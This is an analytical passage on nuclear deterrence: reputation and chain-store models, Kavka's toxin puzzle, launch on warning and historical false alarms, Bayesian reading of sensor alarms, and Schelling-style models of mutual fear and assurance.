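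Joshua Schwartz, who ran the survey experiments on automated threats with Michael Horowitz, is a little more favourable. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), he concludes from five other survey experiments that perceived madness gives a leader a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but does the leader significant harm at home, which may cancel the advantage. This fits McManus's results fairly well, because she also found that madness could sometimes help within a crisis.

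Nixon avoided this political damage at home by hiding his alert from the public, but the secrecy left Moscow with only a faint signal. When a leader acts mad openly, voters and allies see it too. The Washington Examiner's August 2026 opinion article *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* contrasts Nixon with President Trump, who makes such threats openly and regularly. The Cato Institute's opinion piece *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* argues that his threats failed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. One dispute proves little, but in McManus's terms a leader who threatens everybody looks mad by character, which she expects to do harm. Praising unpredictability as a strategy also spoils the effect, because having a strategy requires calculation.

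### The chain store

Instead of acting mad, a defender that faces many challengers can punish the first few to deter the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten (1978) showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* that this common-sense plan is hard to justify.

In his example, a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

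| What happens | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the nineteenth town can work out that the twentieth will enter whatever happens, so a price war in the nineteenth would also achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival enters, the chain always shares, and it earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would earn if they all stayed out. Selten could find no fault in this logic, but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight the early rivals and would be very surprised if that failed.

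David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) offered an explanation in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar one the same year. In both, the rivals are not quite sure what kind of chain they face. They might think there is a 1% chance that it is run by someone who always fights, perhaps out of spite. If an ordinary chain shares a market even once, rivals learn that it is ordinary, and every later one will enter. So an ordinary chain has a reason to fight too while many towns remain.

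A rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 50%. In the last town an ordinary chain never fights, so the rival there stays out only if it is at least 50% sure that the chain is spiteful. With two towns left, 25% is enough, because an ordinary chain would fight some of the time to keep the last rival unsure whether it is spiteful. Each extra town halves the figure again. With seven towns left it is below 0.8%, so a 1% chance that the chain is spiteful is enough to keep the rival out.

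That 1% therefore keeps rivals out of the first 14 towns without a fight. The rival in the fifteenth town enters. An ordinary chain fights it 31% of the time, and deterrence then breaks down over the last few towns. An ordinary chain earns 82 on average, about twice what it would earn if rivals were sure it was ordinary. Almost all of this effect comes from ordinary chains having a reason to act as if they were spiteful, rather than from the spiteful type itself, which almost certainly doesn't exist.

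The result depends on what kind of odd behaviour the rivals suspect. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) showed that in a long enough repeated game, a suitably chosen small chance of odd behaviour can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Kreps and Wilson's work therefore shows that reputation can deter, but predicting whether it will in a given case requires knowing what the challengers suspect.

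### When a reputation costs too much

In Selten's example, a price war costs the chain 2 more than sharing the market, and keeping one later rival out is worth 3, so deterring one rival is enough to make up for one fight. More generally, if punishing leaves an ordinary defender c worse off than yielding, and deterring each later challenger saves it s, it will punish for the sake of its reputation only if it expects to deter more than c/s of them.

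In the running example, the defender loses 100 by punishing and 10 by yielding, so c is 90 and s is 10. With eight challengers still to come, a defender who punishes the present one loses an extra 90 and can save at most 80, even if all the others are deterred. An ordinary defender therefore yields, and the challengers can predict this. Since no ordinary defender imitates the type that always punishes, challengers are deterred only if the chance of meeting that type exceeds 9%. A 1% chance is too small, although it was enough to protect 14 of the chain's towns.

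Reputation is an even weaker reason to carry out a threat of all-out nuclear war, because a government that had just fought one would have few later disputes in which to use its reputation, and might no longer exist. Reputation works better for a customs service that fines smugglers, or a state that answers each small tariff with one of its own, because punishing does them little harm and the same situation recurs.

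Brinkmanship can reduce the loss a defender takes to build a reputation. Answering a seizure with a 10% risk of disaster leaves the defender only 9 worse off on average than yielding, which is less than the loss of 10 it avoids if this deters just one later challenger. A nuclear power could therefore gain from building a reputation for running moderate risks, though never from building one for carrying out its worst threat. The gain would still depend on later challengers noticing what it did and thinking their own dispute resembled the earlier one.

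### Intending what one would have no reason to do

A government that cannot rely on reputation might sincerely resolve to retaliate. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asked in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* whether a rational and decent person could do that. He described a situation in which someone can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would kill many innocent people and do no good, so it would be wrong. But if the intention prevents the attack, there will be no retaliation.

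Kavka thought it would then be right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to act on it. This conflicts with the common view that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. He reasoned that an intention can have effects apart from those of the intended act. When someone intends to steal, the main effect of the intention is usually a theft, so we condemn both. In deterrence, the main effect of the intention is that the other side does not attack.

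He also concluded that a rational and good person may be unable to form the intention, because she can see that she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. If enough depends on her forming it, he argued, she may have to corrupt herself, for example by learning to hate the enemy until she would be willing to kill its civilians.

Kavka isolated the difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning and you can keep it whether or not you drink. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would penalise you for not drinking.

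In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. Many people would gladly drink it for that much money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will gain you nothing. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions at will just because having them would benefit us, since an intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself.

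David Gauthier (1984) argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* that the reasons for adopting a plan can also be reasons for carrying it out. Suppose a sincere intention to punish would deter 95% of the challengers in the running example. The defender would then lose 5 on average, compared with 10 if it always yielded, so the plan is worth adopting. For Gauthier, this made it rational to punish the 5% of challengers that seized the prize anyway. The defender knew from the start that the plan might fail, so its failure doesn't show that adopting it was a mistake.

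David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that Gauthier had merged two questions. It can be rational to become someone who will act irrationally, if the reward is big enough, but the later act is still irrational. Lewis saw no contradiction in judging the two steps differently, and he applied the same reasoning to morality. A person who corrupts herself to prevent a war may be right to do so, but she would still do wrong if she then killed innocent people.

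Lewis seems to have the stronger argument. When the defender decides whether to punish, the plan has already failed, and the defender no longer has the choice to which the earlier average of 5 applied. Gauthier later changed his mind about such threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who has the million dollars and drinks the toxin passes this test, because the money outweighs a day's illness. A defender whose threat has failed does not pass, because it would lose 100 by punishing and would have lost only 10 without the plan.

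### Bluffing, and who has to know

If Kavka is right about intentions, a sensible and decent leader who announces that she will retaliate may be bluffing even if she doesn't want to, because she can foresee that she would not do it. An opponent who thinks her sensible and decent can foresee this too. On Gauthier's early view, she could sincerely intend to retaliate, but the threat would deter only opponents who believed that she accepted his argument, and if one of them attacked anyway, she would have to carry it out. On his later view, anyone who knows how she reasons will treat the threat as empty.

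Lewis doubted that real governments need to make this bargain. The weapons exist, and an enemy can't be confident that nobody would fire them, whatever the leaders say or privately intend. If an enemy would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, it has to be about 99% sure that nobody will retaliate before an attack is worthwhile. Few leaders could make an enemy that certain even if they tried. This doubt helps deter a devastating attack on the homeland, where anger alone might lead somebody to retaliate. It is much less effective at deterring an attack on a distant ally, because the enemy may well be 99% sure that nobody would retaliate.

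Lewis's argument also depends on forces that can retaliate, and those forces include thousands of people. If a president tells them that the threat is a bluff, many people will know, and their training may start to reveal it. If he doesn't tell them, they will prepare in earnest, and some may retaliate if they lose contact with him. Retaliation is then still possible, even though he has privately decided against it.

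Each British prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Only the prime minister knows the instructions, because the letters stay sealed and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could therefore order the commanders not to retaliate without anyone else knowing. The crews would not have to pretend to be ready to retaliate, because they would be as ready as ever to obey an order to do so.

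A bluff that involves moving forces is harder to keep secret. In August 1969, two investigators working for a Senate subcommittee learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines. Officers told them the exercises were routine, but they didn't believe it, and the chairman of the foreign relations committee soon wrote to Laird. The investigators feared a real escalation, so this leak made Nixon's feint look more serious, though a different leak could have exposed it.

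The White House kept the purpose of the October alert from almost everyone. Strategic Air Command's officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam. A week after it began, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had noticed and whether the risks were manageable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Secrecy also weakened Nixon's control of the signal, so what Moscow could see reflected the interests of commanders and officials as well as his own. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes some who fought his orders, followed them only in part, or carried them out more vigorously where that suited their own organisations.

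A week after the alert ended, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to Laird that he could not judge its success because nobody had told him its objectives. He suggested that next time at least the two of them and the senior commanders should know the objectives. Sharing them would have made the signal easier to manage, but a dozen or so more people would have learned that the president might be bluffing.

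## Keeping a fast response from starting by mistake

Nixon's officers could carry out the alert of October 1969 without knowing its purpose because nuclear forces train to act on a valid order at any hour. The same forces must also never act without such an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the always/never dilemma. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan wrote that the American nuclear commands faced an impossible task. They had to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, and still make sure that no weapon ever went off by accident or without authority.

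Many safeguards against a mistaken launch also make a genuine order harder to carry out. On the Soviet submarine in 1962, three officers had to approve a launch, so any one of them could prevent a mistake by refusing, but could also have blocked a genuine order by dying or panicking. Passing authority down the ranks makes a genuine response easier to carry out but a mistaken one harder to prevent. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* uses a memorandum by President Eisenhower to discuss why leaders sometimes authorise military action in advance, despite strongly preferring not to. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended escalation more likely.

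### Half an hour, minute by minute

The dilemma is sharpest under launch on warning, in which a state retaliates when sensors indicate an attack, before the attack lands. According to Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, the United States developed this capability because an attack might otherwise destroy most of its nuclear forces, the system for commanding them and even the president before anybody could respond.

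*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how the US warning system worked. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives many of the times. For missiles fired from Soviet territory, the sequence would have run roughly like this.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
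|---|---|
| First few | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| Up to 15 | Duty officers at four command posts compare their data and call in senior commanders if the threat looks possible |
| About 15 | Radars pick up the missiles themselves |
| 15 to 25 | Commanders bring in the president, who has perhaps three to seven minutes to decide |
| About 25 | Last safe moment for an order, because land-based missiles may need five minutes to get away |
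| About 30 | The first warheads land |

Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast leave much less time. On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A radar had actually picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

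A government that can launch on warning doesn't have to do so. In 1997 a Clinton administration official said that the United States had always been technically able to launch on warning but did not rely on it, and that its policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. A Russian planner would see the same missiles and satellites either way, and could not be sure that an American president would wait. The capability may therefore deter even if the chance of using it is small. But the missiles, crews and procedures have to be ready, so a president could still launch on a false alarm.

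### Which states can do it

The United States and Russia both keep large numbers of missiles in silos and operate the warning systems needed to launch them before they are hit. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that both governments insist this posture is necessary and stabilising.

China seems to be building a similar capability, but outsiders disagree about how far it has progressed and whether its policy has changed. In its December 2025 report, quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, and that these were "very likely intended to support" what China calls an early warning counterstrike. It also judged that Chinese satellites could detect a missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command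 centre within three to four minutes. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, concluded that China had all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture.

Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading of the silos, though it may have happened unseen. They think China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Chinese troops have certainly practised something close to launch on warning. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. But the published account does not say whether the battalion had nuclear missiles, and a force might practise fast launches to avoid losing its missiles in a war.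 There is much better evidence that China can launch on warning than that it has decided to depend on doing so. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) likewise warns that worst-case readings of China's nuclear growth are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

### Four false alarms

Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, American warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four cases went to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the president. The rocket body that alarmed Odom caused one of the four, Soviet submarine missiles fired in training caused another, and faults in the warning system caused the other two.

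On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. NORAD, which judges whether a missile attack is under way, had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

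The software imitated the attack officers had trained for, so the pattern gave them no reason for doubt. Wright (2015) says in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they were sceptical anyway because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites reported no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed an attack.

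Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled that Odom had woken the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a phone call, and that Brzezinski was a minute from ringing President Carter when the alarm proved false. The National Security Archive dates Odom's call to the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, so Gates's account is poor evidence of how far either alarm went.

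The fault in June 1980 was much simpler. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At about 2:25 in the morning on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles coming from Soviet territory. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense and the command posts' screens showed different attacks.

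Even so, the incident lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference about 24 minutes after the first reading, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of that procedure. Hart and Goldwater say he called the conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, finds this explanation too generous, since the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

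In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, apparently because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Ground radars later detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

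In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Yeltsin and the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. After a few minutes of tracking, the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

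In all four cases, somebody had time to check the alarm against other evidence. A faster response would have left less time for that.

### What an alarm is worth

How much should an officer believe an alarm? Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming on a given night. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. In 100,000 nights we would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm means an attack only about 1% of the time. More exactly, Bayes' rule gives

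0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%.

The sensor is good, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

A second sensor of the same quality can reduce false alarms if an alarm counts only when both sensors report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will falsely report an attack on the same night only once in a million nights. A real attack is ten times as likely, so an alarm from both means an attack about 91% of the time. However, the pair detects about 98% of attacks instead of 99%, because either sensor can miss one. If an alarm from one sensor were enough, the pair would miss almost no attacks but would give twice as many false alarms as a single sensor. This tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms is a small version of the always/never dilemma.

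The American system uses both satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects, so its two types of sensor are less likely to make the same mistake. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts how a radar in Greenland mistook the moonrise for dozens of Soviet missiles in 1960. A satellite that detects the heat of rocket motors would not have made that mistake. A radar would not have produced the 1983 false alarm, which was caused by sunlight on clouds.

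Independent sensors help much less if their data pass through the same faulty computer. If just one error in ten is shared, both sensors will be wrong at once about one night in 10,000, and an alarm from both will mean an attack only about 9% of the time. If every error is shared, the second sensor adds nothing and the figure falls back to 1%.

| Alarm | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after it |
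|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Two sensors that share one error in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, during a crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Two sensors that share one error in ten, during a crisis | 1 in 100 | 99% |

The 1979 and 1980 faults were of this shared kind, because they arose in the computers that analysed the data or sent the results to several command posts. Officers could catch the 1980 error partly because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data on submarine missiles directly from some sensors. NORAD had no display of what it was sending them. Afterwards, NORAD added a display and changed the format of the test message, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

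Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China's posture probably lacks the American safeguard of checking one kind of sensor against another. They find that Chinese experts are interested in merging data from different sensors and hope artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones. Merging the data may improve detection, but officers who see only the merged result can't use one sensor to check the other.

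The last two rows of the table concern a crisis, when leaders may already think there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that night. The sensor is no more likely to be wrong than before, but a single alarm now implies about a 91% chance of an attack. An officer who dismisses the alarm in peacetime and believes it in a crisis is reasoning correctly both times. But a false alarm from the same faulty chip is far more likely to set off a response in a crisis.

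Even a 91% chance of an attack may not be enough to justify launching. Suppose launching on a false alarm would do 100 units of damage. On a true alarm, the enemy missiles will land either way, so launching might save only 5 units, such as missiles that would otherwise be destroyed. Launching is then better only if the chance of an attack is above 100/105, or about 95%. A single alarm in a crisis doesn't reach that threshold, but alarms from two sensors that share one error in ten exceed it, so a president who followed the arithmetic perfectly would still sometimes launch on a false alarm.

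### Counting the attacks prevented and the accidents added

A government deciding whether to adopt such a posture has to compare the attacks it deters with the mistaken launches it causes. Suppose the posture cuts the chance of attack from 0.10% a year (a lower figure than in the sensor example) to 0.05%. If a mistaken launch would do as much harm as an attack, the posture reduces the total risk only if it adds less than 0.05% a year to the chance of a mistaken launch. Adding 0.02% would lower the total from 0.10% to 0.07%, but adding 0.08% would raise it to 0.13%, even though the posture still halves the chance of attack.

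A rival that copies the posture may also launch by mistake. If each side's posture adds the same risk of a mistaken launch, the first government gains from its posture only if that risk is below 0.025% a year on each side. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An American official did not rule this out, and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

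The senators counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. At that rate, the 0.05% limit means the posture is worthwhile only if the people in the system let fewer than one such alarm in about 5,300 lead to a launch. The officers of 1979 and 1980 handled all four correctly, but four successes are too few to show whether the failure rate is one in 50 or one in 50,000.

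Nobody can measure the yearly chance of attack either, with or without the posture. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but even if the chance had been 4% a year, a run of 77 years without an attack would still happen about one time in 20. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.10% from one of 0.05%. The evidence on mistaken launches is even weaker, because the American war plan has included an option to launch under attack only since the late 1970s. A 6% yearly chance of a mistaken launch would still be just about compatible with the record.

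Engineers can estimate how often a sensor reacts to something harmless in peacetime, but they can't count shared faults that nobody has discovered. Before June 1980, NORAD didn't even record the false data its own equipment produced. Nobody can measure the chance of attack on a particular night of a crisis either, and participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely even about the overall chance of war.

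### Whether to take missiles off alert

Critics of launch on warning want governments to give up the option, or at least to de-alert their missiles so that they take longer to launch. Wright argues that the posture adds very little deterrence. He noted in 2015 that if an attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads, out of a total of 1,500. He finds it absurd to think that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia and 1,050 would not. If he is right, the posture might cut the chance of attack only from 0.10% to, say, 0.099%, and an added accident risk of 0.001% a year would cancel the benefit.

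Wright's count leaves out part of the reason for the posture. Submarines can retaliate only if somebody survives to give the order, and an attack might kill the president first. Winnefeld accepts that stable deterrence depends on being able to respond to a first strike, but he argues for adding an option to delay the response. Yarynich said something similar about Perimeter, that a leader who is sure retaliation will follow has less reason to hurry.

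Some government officials also had doubts. In 1979 Odom, the officer who received the call about Oregon, objected to the new launch-under-attack option. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He also thought the retaliatory missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

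Sagan criticises the organisations that run these systems. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which complex systems can be expected to produce. He thinks defence officials learned too little from them because they blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of the way they had designed parts of the system. He also points out that the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute.

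The events of 1980 support him fairly well. In March, NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. Less than three months later, a different fault caused new false alarms. NORAD had intended the line-checking message to make the system more reliable, but the message made it possible for a chip fault to look like an attack. Even a separate test computer, which NORAD had requested before the November alarm but not received for lack of funds, would not have prevented these alarms.

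Defenders of the system answer that the people in it did their jobs. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent because an attack would have required many more decisions. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of anything irreversible. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war, and he also objects to calling American missiles "hair-trigger" weapons.

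As far as the published documents show, nobody came near to ordering a launch in June 1980. But a few well-handled alarms can't establish Brown's "no chance", especially when they came at a time when nobody was expecting war. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also doubts that relying on people is safe, because officers gave so much weight to one screen when other data indicated there was no attack. On 6 June, officers already knew that the system was producing false numbers, yet Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for another 13 minutes after NORAD and the Pentagon had finished.

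Wright reports another argument that officials make against de-alerting. If both sides took their missiles off alert and a crisis followed, each might rush to put them back on alert before the other did, for fear of being struck first. Wright replies that a government that had removed launch on warning from its war plans would have no reason to put its missiles back on alert. This reply works if the change is permanent and the other side believes that it is. But war plans are secret, and a government can rewrite them much faster than it can build missiles, so its rival may still prepare to rush its own missiles back on alert.

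China's forces are a partial test of the official argument, because most of them would already have to go on alert during a crisis. In an April 2026 report, the Chinese government said that its forces keep a moderate level of alert in normal times and raise it under nuclear threat, partly to deter an attack. An adversary might misread the higher alert as preparation to strike. But Kristensen and colleagues note that China hides many of its launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas, where even a large attack could not destroy all of them. A race to re-alert is most dangerous when the slower side could lose its ability to retaliate. Before a government can safely make its missiles slower to launch, it therefore needs to make sure that enough of its forces, and somebody with authority to use them, would survive an attack.

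## Assuring the other side that it is safe if it holds back

Protected forces let a government wait before it retaliates. They also help assure the other side that it will be safe if it holds back. Unless the other side believes this, it has no reason to comply. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation" if it is to coerce anyone.

Extortion fails if victims aren't assured that paying will spare them. In May 2017, criminals linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers with a virus called WannaCry and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was real, since the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to think that paying would unlock them. After a week only about 300 had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion. Some of the others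 may have had backups and not needed to pay.

### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

The same chapter describes an "assurance dilemma," in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable can make its promise less believable. An army massed on the border shows that an attack is possible, but it also suggests that one is coming even if the other side holds back.

A target that complies may still be punished, even if the government threatening it meant its promise to hold back. The government may have attached several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one demand brings no relief. Allies or domestic rivals who want more may carry out the punishment themselves. The target's concession may also reveal something, such as a secret weapons programme, that leads the government to demand more.

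The chapter's most striking example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. The ambassador offered more, but Washington refused and ended the talks. When negotiations resumed in November, Roosevelt added ten demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked. The chapter accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war started by a fanatical, militaristic government. Its main cases are also about compellence, so they are less direct evidence about deterrence.

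### A game of mutual fear

Schelling illustrated the problem with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

In an example with two states, neither loses anything if neither strikes. If only one strikes, it loses 20 and the other loses 100. If both strike, each loses 60. Neither state wants a war, because even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace.

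Suppose one state believes the other will attack with probability a. Its expected loss is 20(1 − a) + 60a if it strikes and 100a if it waits. Striking is better once a exceeds 1/3, because the state loses 20 if it strikes when no attack was coming, and waiting when an attack is coming adds 40 to its loss compared with striking.

The table changes the starting numbers to show what different forces do to this threshold.

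| Situation | Loss from striking alone | Loss if both strike | Loss from waiting while the other strikes | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20 | 60 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Better-protected forces | 20 | 60 | 70 | 2/3 |
| More effective first strike | 5 | 60 | 100 | 1/9 |
| Vast arsenals that survive any attack | 90 | 100 | 100 | Never |

Military readiness can therefore calm a rivalry or make it more dangerous, depending on what it protects. Missile shelters reduce the loss from waiting, so their owner can be more afraid of an attack without striking first. They also make the rival's first strike less effective. If one state's shelters raised the rival's loss from striking alone from 20 to 50, the rival's threshold would rise from about 33% to about 56%.

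A missile shield over a state's cities can make its rival feel less safe. If the state strikes first and destroys most of the rival's missiles, the shield may be able to stop the few that remain. The state would then lose less by striking first, so its rival has more reason to expect an attack.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that two states' fear of each other does not keep growing until one attacks, provided both calculate carefully and know the basic risks. Suppose everybody knows there is a 10% chance that each government will attack for no good reason, through madness or an accident. That is below the 1/3 threshold for striking first, so neither has reason to do so. Each can see this about the other, so the risk from each stays at 10%. But if the figure for just one government were 40%, the other would strike to protect itself. The first would foresee this and strike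 too, which would make war certain.

The danger can grow gradually when governments respond to fear by adjusting their warning systems. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and starts acting on weaker evidence too. Schelling saw this as the mechanical counterpart of two nervous people with guns.

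*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows that fear can also spread when governments don't know each other's motives. In its model, each government chooses to be aggressive or peaceful. Suppose a government gains 5 by being aggressive towards a peaceful neighbour and loses 100 if it is peaceful while the neighbour is aggressive. A government that is aggressive also loses an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, and only that government knows the amount.

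Governments with a cost below 5 are aggressive whatever they expect the other side to do. They make up only about 6% of governments, but the chance of meeting one is enough to make those with costs up to about 10 aggressive too. That raises the aggressive share to 11%, which frightens the next group, and so on until every government is aggressive. If costs ran up to 120 instead, a sixth of governments would stay peaceful even if they were sure of an attack, and fear would stop spreading once 20% of governments were aggressive.

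Small differences in what each side knows can be enough to destroy peace. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper; final version 2010) models two groups that each have a very accurate but private estimate of what peace is worth. If the groups are equally armed, peace survives only if they would lose more by attacking by mistake than by waiting by mistake, which in effect means the threshold in the table has to be above 1/2. With the starting numbers above, the loss is 20 from a mistaken attack and 40 from a mistaken wait, so peace collapses although both sides prefer it. With better-protected forces, the losses are 20 and 10, and peace holds.

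If both groups could coordinate perfectly, more weapons on both sides would always make peace easier to keep, because war would be worse. When each group relies on private estimates, more weapons can also make a surprise attack worse for the victim, which increases the temptation to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles seem to fuel civil wars. They also find that unequal strength can help, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains little by striking first. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquering it unattractive. Nobody can measure these losses well enough to apply the condition to two real states, so the model is more useful for judging which changes would help.

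### When firmness deters and when it starts a spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1976) contrasted two ways of understanding an opponent. In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and takes concessions as weakness, so firmness restrains it. In the spiral model, the opponent is mainly afraid and takes firmness as a sign of hostile plans, so it arms itself and frightens the first side in turn. Britain's concessions to Hitler in 1938 are the usual example of mistaking an expansionist opponent for a frightened one. The usual example of the opposite mistake is July 1914, although Trachtenberg disputes that reading.

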